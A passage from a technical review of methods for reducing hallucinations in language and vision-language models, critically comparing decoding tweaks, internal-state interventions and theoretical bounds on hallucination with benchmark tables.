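The new methods also use information that DoLa does not. ActLCD learns from text in which each token is labelled for whether to apply the contrast. PruneCD selects the layers to skip by measuring which ones matter most for TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which it gained most. Its answers often began with "I have no comment" and continued with a reason, and the judges gave such answers full marks for both truthfulness and informativeness. On ordinary factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, PruneCD raised the share of exactly correct answers by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. If DoLa fails because its early layer is uninformative,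 as the PruneCD paper argues, fixing that adds about one correct answer per hundred of these questions.

DESCAPE's results raise a different doubt. Ryu and colleagues switch off part of seven neighbouring layers and measure how much each token's probability falls:

δ = log p(token, all layers) − log p(token, part of the layers switched off)

The DESCAPE team found unusually high values of δ more often at hallucinated tokens than at others. DESCAPE therefore lowers a token's score if δ is above 3, meaning the token is at least 20 times as probable with the layers working as without them. It adds a small bonus for moderate values. PruneCD also compares the full model with one that lacks some of its middle layers, but it rewards a token more as this ratio grows. The two methods remove different parts of the layers and treat the highest ratios in opposite ways, yet both teams report better TruthfulQA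 scores with Llama-3.1-8B. At least one of the explanations for these gains is probably incomplete.

Measuring δ at every step requires a second run of the model, so DESCAPE normally estimates it with a small trained network. With all three models, the estimate gave slightly better combined TruthfulQA scores than the real measurement, which would be surprising if the gains came from δ itself. DESCAPE's most impressive result was a rise in Llama's FActScore from 47.1 to 67.2, but Mistral gained only 0.9 points and Qwen 0.1.

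A competitor's result is more convincing when it goes against the competitor's interest. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that DoLa gained almost 14 points with Mistral. But competitors do not always want DoLa to fail, since some build on it. Sakai and colleagues changed only how DoLa picks a layer, so their method depends on the rest of it working.

Agreement between rival teams is useful because they tune their baselines separately. Two teams found that DoLa made Mistral's reasoning worse, which makes the result more credible, but both used the DoLa implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library, so a flaw in that code would affect both results. The teams agree most clearly that a gain on one model is a poor guide to how the next will perform.

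### Confidence and speed

A product can reduce its errors by declining to answer when the model is unsure, but this works only if the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Hashimoto and colleagues, who were not promoting a factuality method, tested how decoding affects the ranking of answers by confidence in question answering, summarisation, translation and programming. A perfect ranking scores 100. The table shows average scores for two measures of confidence: the probability of the whole answer and the entropy at each token.

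| Model | Answer probability, greedy → DoLa | Token entropy, greedy → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.0 → 19.1 | 17.9 → 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B (RLHF) | 23.6 → 19.7 | 22.4 → 18.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 30.5 → 30.8 | 26.8 → 25.4 |

DoLa made the ranking worse in five of the six comparisons. It also lowered average entropy everywhere except on Llama 2's news summaries, so the models mostly became more confident, but in a less useful way. The plausibility cut-off alone may explain part of the drop in entropy.

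SLED did far worse. On trivia questions with Llama 2, the ranking score based on answer probability fell from 63.0 to −12.7, meaning wrong answers tended to get more confidence than right ones. This figure is doubtful because the uncertainty score averaged about −1,700 for SLED. That score is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it cannot be below zero. The program was probably treating SLED's adjusted scores as probabilities when they were not.

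With Llama-3.1-8B, Ryu and colleagues measured 25.0 milliseconds per token for greedy decoding, 26.9 for SLED (1.08 times as long), 27.8 for DoLa (1.11 times) and 180.8 for Self-Refine (7.24 times). At these speeds, a 100-token answer takes 2.5 seconds with greedy decoding, 2.8 with DoLa and 18 with Self-Refine.

DoLa's developers reported a slowdown of 1% to 8%, but other teams mostly found more. Yu and colleagues measured 16%, and Sakai and colleagues measured 24% with LLaMA-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured 2% to 56% with other models and 33% with Llama-3.1-8B, three times what Ryu's team found for the same model. The slowdown depends on the software and hardware as well as the method.

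### Which products could use these methods

Which of these remedies a company can use depends on its access to the model. DoLa, SLED and the four newer methods all need predictions from inside the model. An interface that returned the final score of every token would not be enough, because it would not include the early layers. So only the provider could add a layer contrast to closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

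Temperature, top-p and repetition penalties are easier to offer, since a customer only has to send a number with the request. Customers can run Self-Refine without the provider's help, but they would wait longer for answers and pay for extra tokens.

Companies that run open models themselves have more options. The Transformers library includes DoLa, so they can turn it on without implementing it themselves. Because results differ between laboratories, these companies have good reason to test DoLa on their own model and prompts first, comparing it with greedy decoding under the same repetition penalty.

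None of these five studies measured errors in a commercial product, with or without a correction feature. Their benchmark scores come from models running alone, while a product may also search for documents, filter answers or send doubtful cases to a person. To measure the benefit in use, a company would have to assign real requests at random to the normal or the modified system, have people check the answers, and count both the false answers per request and the correct answers lost.

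## Experiments that intervene on causes inside the model

Benchmark comparisons show whether a remedy reduces errors, but rarely why. To find causes, some researchers change one internal state while the model runs, such as the output of a single attention head. They keep the input and all earlier computation fixed and check whether the hallucination goes away. If it does, that state helped produce it.

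A pattern that accompanies hallucination is weaker evidence of a cause than an intervention that changes the output. Suppose one attention head is unusually active whenever a captioning model mentions a bench that isn't in the photograph. The head may cause the mistake, or its activity may reflect uncertainty that arose in earlier layers. Switching the head off distinguishes these cases, because the bench disappears only if the head contributed. The evidence behind OPERA's attention penalty is correlational, as is the layer-by-layer reading of VCD by Bendre and colleagues. Huang likewise treats an internal state that predicts whether a statement is true as only a candidate place to intervene. In his review, which emphasises interventions, 48 of the 116 works change internal states, and 29 of those date from 2026.

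A successful intervention can also mislead. A badly damaged model would stop mentioning benches simply because it would mention very little. A good experiment therefore needs a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

### Missing facts and wrong choices

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, traced factual errors in Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, three open models from 2023 or earlier. The models completed short statements such as "The capital city of France is". (This is not the team that developed PruneCD.)

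Earlier research suggested that a model recalls such a fact in two steps, either of which can fail. While the model processes the subject, "France", its lower layers add associated facts, such as Paris, Europe and the euro. This happens mainly in the MLPs, the components that process every token separately. Attention in the upper layers then selects the fact that completes the statement.

To sort the errors, the team converted the MLP outputs into scores for every token in the vocabulary. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of tokens (the top 320 for Llama 2) at any layer, they assumed the model had supplied the fact but failed to select it. Otherwise, they counted the fact as missing.

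| Model | Statements completed correctly | Errors with the fact missing | Errors in selecting the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

These shares depend on the threshold. A well-known country's name might reach the top 320 for almost any question about a place, so the method could overstate how often the model had the right fact available. Converting internal states into token scores is also least reliable in the early layers, as the team acknowledges.

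The sorting only reads internal states. The causal test takes three runs:

1. The model makes its usual error. The program records the internal states and how much more probable the wrong answer is than the right one.
2. The program adds random noise to the subject's representation and keeps the noise that makes the model favour the right answer.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but puts back one state from the first run. If the wrong answer regains its lead, that state carries the error.

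The states with the largest effects came from MLPs in the lower layers for errors with a missing fact, and from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer, for selection errors. This agrees with the sorting, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because the swaps changed the models' preferences.

The test has weak points. The formal procedure puts the faulty state into the corrected run, but the explanation describes the opposite swap. The test also compares the right answer with only one wrong answer, so a third answer could still outrank both. Noise reversed the preference in only 14% of attempts when the fact was missing, compared with 55% for selection errors. The causal evidence for missing facts therefore comes from a small, selected group of runs, and in some of them the noise may only have made the wrong answer less likely.

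Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain when a fact was missing, but they report lower average entropy for missing facts (4.54) than for selection errors (4.76), which indicates slightly more certainty. This bears on penalties for uncertainty, because with values this close, entropy would be a poor guide to which fault had occurred.

### Which fault a change to the final scores could repair

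If these two faults are real, whether a decoding tweak can work may depend on which one caused the error. This is inferred from the tracing results, which did not test it directly. Suppose a model has retrieved both Brandt and Doyle as mayors and wrongly selects Brandt. "Doyle" probably still has a fairly high final score, so a modest adjustment could put it first. If the model has retrieved nothing about Doyle, that name probably scores no higher than many other surnames, and the adjustment would have to pick one without any information about which is right.

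The team's tests of DoLa offer some support. The team took questions that each model had answered wrongly, reworded them, and measured how many it answered correctly with DoLa. They also checked how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model | Natural Questions, wrong answers fixed | Natural Questions, right answers lost | TruthfulQA, wrong answers fixed | TruthfulQA, right answers lost |
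|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 27.0% | 30.4% | 43.4% | 19.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.8% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-J | 16.8% | 28.3% | 37.9% | 10.0% |

DoLa fixed fewer errors on Natural Questions, where Yu and colleagues believe the models often lack the facts. At the rates in the table, DoLa would improve Llama 2's overall score on that dataset only if the model originally got more than about 53% of the questions wrong.

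This support is limited because the team did not trace the errors on either benchmark to one fault or the other. TruthfulQA was also a multiple-choice test here, so a model could sometimes answer correctly by chance. DoLa fixed the fewest Natural Questions errors in GPT-J, the model with the most missing facts. This seems to fit the inference, but GPT-J may also be harder to correct by any method, since showing the models five solved examples produced the same ranking, with 27.5% of errors fixed for Llama 2, 22.6% for Pythia and 13.8% for GPT-J.

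The team's own remedy fixed 44% to 48% of the Natural Questions errors. It retrains the model on the right answers to the same questions in their original wording, so it can add facts the model lacked. This makes the comparison unfair to DoLa, which doesn't use the answers.

### Adding a fixed vector

In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, an early attempt to make a model more truthful by changing its internal states. In Huang's description, this type of method uses trained classifiers to choose attention heads and adds a vector to their output while the model writes. With LLaMA-7B, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 42.3%.

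The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the typical probability it gave that token fell by about 22%.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can make a model more cautious in general but contains no information about who is mayor. In that respect it resembles a constant shift, applied inside the model instead of to the final scores. It also had no clear advantage over DoLa, a heuristic. DoLa's gain on the same measure with LLaMA-7B was slightly larger in its developers' tests, although the different baselines suggest the two set-ups were not identical.

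### Weakening the influence of earlier text

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, choose a different intervention for each token. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens. In a model that reads images, the sum divides exactly into an image part and a text part. The effect of each part is

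effect = score with both parts − score without that part

For captions, the score is the log probability of the word the model is about to write. For yes-or-no questions, it is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no".

Suppose the next word is "bench", and in one head the image part lowers its score while the text part raises it. The method treats this as a sign that language habits are overriding the picture, and multiplies the text part by a number between 0 and 0.5. If instead the image part raises the score and the text part lowers it, the number is between 0.5 and 1. The method leaves heads unchanged when their two parts agree. Among the conflicting heads, it changes only a limited number, those in which the text part has by far the larger effect.

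Switching off each head in turn would be far too slow, so the program estimates the effects from a gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to small changes. Cheng and colleagues compared these estimates with real interventions on 50 questions. The estimates had the right direction for both effects in 86.7% of cases, so the method misjudges the relationship between image and text in about one head in eight.

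They also found that a head's share of attention to the image does not predict whether the image part raises or lowers the "yes" score. It lowered the score in 50.3% of all cases and in 51.5% of cases among the heads that attended to the image most. They call this harmful visual content, but half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, for which the image should lower the "yes" score. The finding does show that a penalty based only on attention to the image cannot account for which answer the image supports.

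For captions of up to 512 tokens, the results were strong:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Object recall | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.8% | 15.9% | 77.3% | 93.4 |
| VCD | 51.6% | 14.9% | 77.2% | 101.9 |
| OPERA | 44.6% | 12.8% | 78.5% | 95.3 |
| Causal route gating | 34.2% | 11.2% | 77.8% | 98.1 |

The captions became slightly longer and mentioned as many real objects as before, so the improvement didn't come from writing less or leaving real objects out. CHAIR-S fell by a similar amount for Qwen-VL-Chat, from 50.2% to 32.4%, and its recall rose. Generating each token took 2.27 times as long as normal, compared with 2.01 times for VCD and 7.12 times for OPERA.

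It is less clear that resolving conflicts caused the improvement. The developers regard heads in which the text overrules the image as characteristic of hallucination. Yet when they treated only heads with the opposite conflict, LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 35.2%, just one point worse than with the full method. Weakening the text's influence in almost any set of heads might therefore help. The study did not test this by applying the same reductions to randomly chosen heads.

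In another variation, the method acted only on the first token of each caption, with captions limited to 128 tokens. CHAIR-S was 45.3%, compared with 34.2% when the method acted on every token. The study reports no score without the method at that limit, so it is unclear whether acting on the first token alone helped.

The unaltered model's score of 52.8% in the main caption test may also be a weak baseline. OPERA reports 45.0% for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and the same 512-token limit. Against that figure, the gain would be about 11 points instead of 19.

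### A yes-or-no test against an earlier placebo

The POPE baseline is also weak. Cheng and colleagues say they use greedy decoding by default, but their accuracies for unaltered LLaVA and for VCD match those VCD's developers published for direct sampling. The table shows their results beside the greedy and placebo results from *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. The "yes" rates for causal route gating and its baseline are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

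| Questions and method | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, baseline in the gating study | 83.3% | 72.8% | 6.2% |
| Random, greedy | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| Random, close calls to "yes" | 89.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% |
| Random, causal route gating | 90.3% | 82.8% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial, baseline in the gating study | 79.0% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
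| Adversarial, greedy | 83.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial, close calls to "yes" | 83.6% | 83.7% | 16.5% |
| Adversarial, causal route gating | 84.4% | 80.4% | 11.5% |

Compared with greedy decoding, the apparent gains of 7.0 and 5.5 points shrink to 3.2 and 0.8. The remaining gain on the random questions is still impressive, because the method correctly identified 6.5 points more of the objects present with almost no increase in false "yes" answers. A constant push toward "yes" would normally raise both rates, as the close-call rule did. On the adversarial questions, both rates rose, so a shift in the threshold for answering "yes" could explain much of the difference. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

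Some of the published scores also cannot be right. LLaVA's reported accuracy on the popular questions is 88.4%. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, that requires an F1 of at least 86.9%, but the reported F1 is 86.5%. Two of the three Qwen2.5-VL results have the same problem. The team also chose the range of layers for LLaVA by comparing accuracies on the popular questions, and the best accuracy from that search is the one in the main results.

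### Removing directions associated with false objects

Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, prepare their correction in advance. Their method, CIPHER, looks for a pattern in the model's internal states that appears when the image contains something the caption does not mention:

1. GPT-3.5 adds plausible but false objects to the captions of 5,000 photographs.
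2. An image generator partly scrambles each photograph and rebuilds it to fit the false caption, for example by adding a bunch of grapes. Five versions of each photograph give 25,000 altered images.
3. The vision-language model reads the true caption with the original photograph and with the altered ones. The program subtracts the resulting internal states.
4. A standard decomposition finds the main directions in these differences. The developers keep eight for LLaVA-1.5, 64 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2.

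When the model later describes a new photograph, CIPHER removes the part of its internal state that lies along those directions:

new state = state − Σ (state · direction) × direction

In two dimensions, if the state is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). The program does this at every token in the upper half of the model.

CIPHER uses beam search with three beams, so ordinary beam search is the fairest baseline. The table gives CHAIR-S for captions of up to 64 tokens.

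| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.4% | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| Beam search | 19.5% | 30.1% | 20.3% |
| VCD | 20.3% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| OPERA | 17.5% | 29.7% | 20.1% |
| Nullu | 15.2% | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| CIPHER | 13.1% | 18.5% | 13.6% |

Nullu also removes directions from the model's internal states, but finds them by altering captions instead of images. All the figures except CIPHER's come from the Nullu study.

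A second test checked longer captions for plausible objects that were not in the image. LLaVA's captions mentioned about 10.1% of them with greedy decoding and 8.0% with CIPHER, calculated from the published precision and recall. This improvement is smaller than in the CHAIR test, but it cannot be explained by captions leaving objects out, because the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 64.1% to 64.6%.

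The directions may not represent hallucination. An image generator changes textures and fine detail as well as adding grapes, and the subtraction picks up all of these changes. Dastmalchi and colleagues found that simple classifiers could distinguish original from altered images at every layer with 86% to 89% accuracy. They interpret this as a strong hallucination signal, but the classifiers may partly have detected traces of the generator. Rebuilding the photographs with their true captions would produce similar traces without the false objects, which would show how much the traces contribute to the classifiers' accuracy.

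The layer tests do not locate a cause either. LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 13.1% with CIPHER applied to layers 16 to 32, 13.5% with layers 8 to 16 and 14.5% with layers 28 to 32, but 18.1% with layers 16 to 24. The result for layers 8 to 16 would be surprising if the upper layers held the cause. The developers chose the layers and the number of directions by their CHAIR scores, so the best result probably makes CIPHER look somewhat better than it is.

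### Causal methods against heuristics

Methods that change an internal state are causal in that the change affects the output, but this does not prove that the state caused the original error. Both 2026 methods also alter many states at once, so their benchmark scores are weaker evidence about causes than results from swapping a single state. The table lists the controls that would help distinguish a targeted repair from a general disturbance.

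| Control | Causal route gating | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Stated as the default, but LLaVA's POPE baseline matches sampling results | Yes, and beam search |
| Random heads or directions, with an equally large change | No | No |
| Constant shift toward "yes" or "no" | No | No, but its main tests score captions, where such a shift does not apply |

A fair random control for CIPHER would have to remove as much from LLaVA's internal states as CIPHER does, because removing eight random directions out of thousands would on average take away very little.

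The main evidence for causal methods comes from captions. Both methods reduced hallucinated objects by more than VCD or OPERA did in the same tables, and their captions did not mention fewer real objects. VCD failed to beat greedy decoding in the placebo experiments. Adding VCD to causal route gating raised LLaVA's POPE accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

This evidence is weaker because inventors again tested their own methods on POPE and CHAIR, with settings they had tuned on the same benchmarks. The heuristics also perform worse in competitors' tests than in their own developers' tests. For LLaVA-1.5 with a 64-token limit, OPERA's developers reported a CHAIR-S of 14.2% for OPERA, while the CIPHER study reported 17.5%, although the greedy baselines were almost identical (20.6% and 20.4%). CIPHER's lead over OPERA is therefore about one point using the OPERA developers' figure, or more than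 four using the CIPHER study's.

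## What theory says about the limits of changing only the output

Theory might show how much any remedy of this kind could achieve, whereas experiments show only what particular remedies achieved on particular models. Two well-known results are a lower bound on the errors of calibrated models and a proof that every model must err somewhere. Neither shows that all such remedies must fail, although both seem to.

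### Facts seen once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the statement, but it can know about the lunch only if the training text mentions it. Kalai and Vempala ask how often a model will invent such facts even if its training text is entirely true.

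Kalai and Vempala's answer depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicted a 30% chance of rain. They apply the same idea to whole pieces of information. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with about the same probability have an average frequency in real text that matches that probability. Initial training pushes a model toward calibration because it rewards accurate predictions of text.

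Alan Turing's method can estimate how much future text will contain facts absent from the training data, using the share of observations that occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the factual statements in the training data occur only once, about 20% of future statements will contain facts absent from that data. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

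In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where *n* is the number of training documents. It assumes that the documents are independent and truthful, that each contains at most one fact, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also assumes that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true or common. Someone who eats the same lunch every day violates this last assumption, because a model can guess the next lunch. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without part of this assumption, the error term grows with the size of the training set, so for a large enough set the bound guarantees nothing.

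Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. They note that references to books and articles usually appear many times in training data, so the bound does not explain why models invent citations, a common type of hallucination.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and to training data that include "I don't know". For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that

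error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that give a birthday found nowhere else in the data. *W* is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model gives answers it rates as likely with how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. *W* is 364, so the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model will give a false date in at least 18% of cases. With one million statements and the same share of single mentions, the third term is almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. With 10,000 statements, there is no guaranteed minimum.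 The share of single mentions indicates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. The people mentioned once are not necessarily the ones whose birthdays the model gets wrong.

### Two ways to escape the bound

According to both papers, hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and the bound does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated. Training after the initial phase can also make a model less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test.

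Changing the decoding rule can have the same effect. Lower temperatures, greedy decoding, sampling cut-offs and contrastive decoding all produce text with different probabilities from those the model assigned. Suppose, as an idealised case, that the training text answers birthday questions with "I don't know" 10% of the time and with a date otherwise. Asked about a stranger, a calibrated model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% over 365 dates, or about 0.25% each. Sampling would therefore invent a date 90% of the time. Since "I don't know" is more probable than any single date, a rule that always picks the most probable complete answer would remove every invented birthday.

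Decoders choose one token at a time, so they can miss "I don't know" even when it is the most probable complete answer. If a model asked for a birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates, "I don't know" is about 19 times as likely as any single date. But if dates begin with the month, each month has a probability of 7% to 8% as the first token, so greedy decoding picks a month and then invents a birthday. Beam search with five beams also drops "I don't know" at the first step. The bound therefore does not prove that decoding tweaks must fail, but in this example their success depends on how much probability the model gives to declining and on whether the decoding rule can find that answer.

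### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why models so rarely decline to answer, even after further training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing errors. Developers who choose between models by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

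The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points (the paper's text gives two, but its formula gives three). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

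The same incentive affects tests of decoding methods. POPE accepts only "yes" or "no". TruthfulQA's combined score gives zero to both "I have no comment" and a false answer, so LLaMA-33B could score higher with DoLa while making more false statements. Anyone who tunes a decoding method on such a score will tend to pick settings that make the model guess.

A decoding method also has to output some token at every step. The model can decline only by writing out a refusal, and a model that has learned to guess gives refusals little probability. Temperature and truncation cannot make a refusal the top-ranked option. Contrastive methods can, but they can also make refusals less likely. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa made "no comment" replies much rarer, while contrasting with the smaller LLaMA-7B made them more common. Neither method includes a rule for when the model should decline.

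Systems that look things up have the same incentive problem. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still favours a guess.

### A proof that every model errs somewhere

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a broader result. They treat a model as a computable function that turns each input into an output, and truth as another function that gives each input exactly one right output. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

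The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets. It starts with a list of all the models at every stage of training and a list of all possible inputs. The right output for the first input is defined as something other than what the first model produces, the right output for the second input as something other than what the second model produces, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the right output for each input differs from the outputs of all the models up to that position in the list, so each model is wrong on every input from its own position onward.

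The proof guarantees errors by defining truth to contradict the models, so it does not show that they will be wrong about facts such as mayors or birthdays. Its definition of hallucination also treats a model that errs on one of infinitely many inputs the same as a model that is usually wrong. Because each input has only one right output, "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to this last point.

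*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as desired, even if infinitely many inputs cause one. By this account, the diagonal argument cannot explain failures in practice, which come from the data or the algorithm.

The theorem also doesn't help compare remedies. It applies equally to a model with DoLa and the same model without it, because both are computable functions. A method that reduced errors on real questions from 20% to 0.01% would not contradict the theorem.

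### Contrast as a guess about a larger model

The theory of contrastive decoding makes more specific predictions. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) analyse the original version, which contrasts a large model with a small one from the same family. The two differ mainly in size, so the difference between their logits shows how a token's score changes as models grow. Contrastive decoding extends that trend. With α at 1, the logit form of the score is

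2 × logit_large − logit_small = logit_large + (logit_large − logit_small)

This adds the change in logit from the small model to the large one onto the large model's logit. If the logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, the result is the logit of an imaginary model that is larger than the large model by the same factor that the large model is larger than the small one. The two Pythia models in the study have 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of about 99, so the imaginary model would have about 680 billion.

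Chang and colleagues prove the general case for the score logit_large − logit_small/*T*, where *T* is greater than 1. If the straight-line assumption holds, this score equals the imaginary model's logit multiplied by 1 − 1/*T*, and the imaginary model's size is

(size_large^*T* ÷ size_small)^(1/(*T* − 1))

The Pythia example corresponds to a *T* of 2. As *T* rises, the imaginary model shrinks toward the size of the large one, so the method extrapolates less far. The imaginary model's size grows without limit as *T* approaches 1, so the theorem doesn't cover a contrast that gives both models equal weight.

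Both models should therefore have similar training data. If the small model's data made it more likely to write "Biden" and less likely to write "Trump", the contrast would favour "Trump" for reasons unrelated to size or accuracy.

A straight line is a good guess when a token's score is still rising steadily, for example because the large model has begun to learn a difficult fact, but a poor one when the score has levelled off. One of the study's examples is a question whose clues clearly point to bees. The logits below are invented.

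| Candidate | Small model | Large model | Straight-line extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Invertebrates | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Even the small model predicts "bees", so that word's score has little room to rise, and the rare word "invertebrates" overtakes it. The plausibility cut-off does not prevent this, because the large model gives "invertebrates" 13.5% of the probability it gives "bees", above the usual minimum of 10%. Chang and colleagues call this failure "obvious blindness".

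Their alternative uses several model sizes to fit curves that can level off, then retrains the small model to produce the resulting predictions. In their tests, Pythia 6.9B with this method was better than the unaltered Pythia 12B at predicting the right words on two benchmarks. This suggests that the trend across sizes contains useful information that a straight line only partly captures.

The proof concerns contrast with a smaller model, so it does not automatically extend to DoLa, which uses an early layer, or VCD, which uses a noisy image. That would require showing that scores change linearly there too. Extrapolation also cannot supply a missing fact. If neither model has seen a person's birthday, the score for the right date has no upward trend to extend.

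### What a model can gain by re-reading itself

A common argument against self-correction is that a frozen model (one whose parameters no longer change) cannot gain information by re-reading its own answer. The second pass uses only the same parameters, the same question and some random numbers, so it cannot contain knowledge of the world that was missing from the first.

This argument is sound for facts the model lacks. If the training data never mentioned someone's birthday, each guess has about a one-in-365 chance of being right, however many drafts the model writes. An example from Kalai and colleagues shows that the same limit applies to decoding rules. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from only the previous two, so they make the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". A rule that uses only those predictions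 has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time.

The argument fails for facts that the model has stored but does not express. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that, for all three models tested, scores computed from a model's internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones better than scores based on its outputs did, by a relative average of 40%.

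In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts models store but fail to recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article's text up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played their first show, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first show at that club.

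The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When the models could reason before answering, they failed to recall only 11% or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. This difference supports the view that most of the gain came from better access to existing knowledge.

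The tests may overstate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four. The facts also came from Wikipedia, so they are more likely than most to appear in training data. Smaller models had stored far fewer of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Re-reading can therefore probably recover fewer facts from the small models that most studies of decoding use.

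Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation alone. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching the model into reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. Performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

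The content of the reasoning also matters. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list of the first nine kings from its own earlier reasoning, but not when they replaced the list with filler of similar length. The model already had the information, and listing related facts made it accessible.

The facts a model generates while reasoning can also mislead it. When all the checked facts were true, 41.4% of the final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions partly explain the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Keeping only reasoning that mentioned facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. Checking correctness relied on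 outside evidence from web search.

These findings apply differently to each remedy. Temperature and penalties act on the final scores after the model has computed them, so they give it no extra steps in which to find a fact. Contrasting layers can use information from inside the model, which might help if the model has retrieved the right fact but selected another, one of the two faults found in the tracing experiments. Self-correction adds computation, so it can recover stored facts, as the separate checking questions in Chain-of-Verification seem to do, but its overall benefit still depends on how many right answers it makes wrong.

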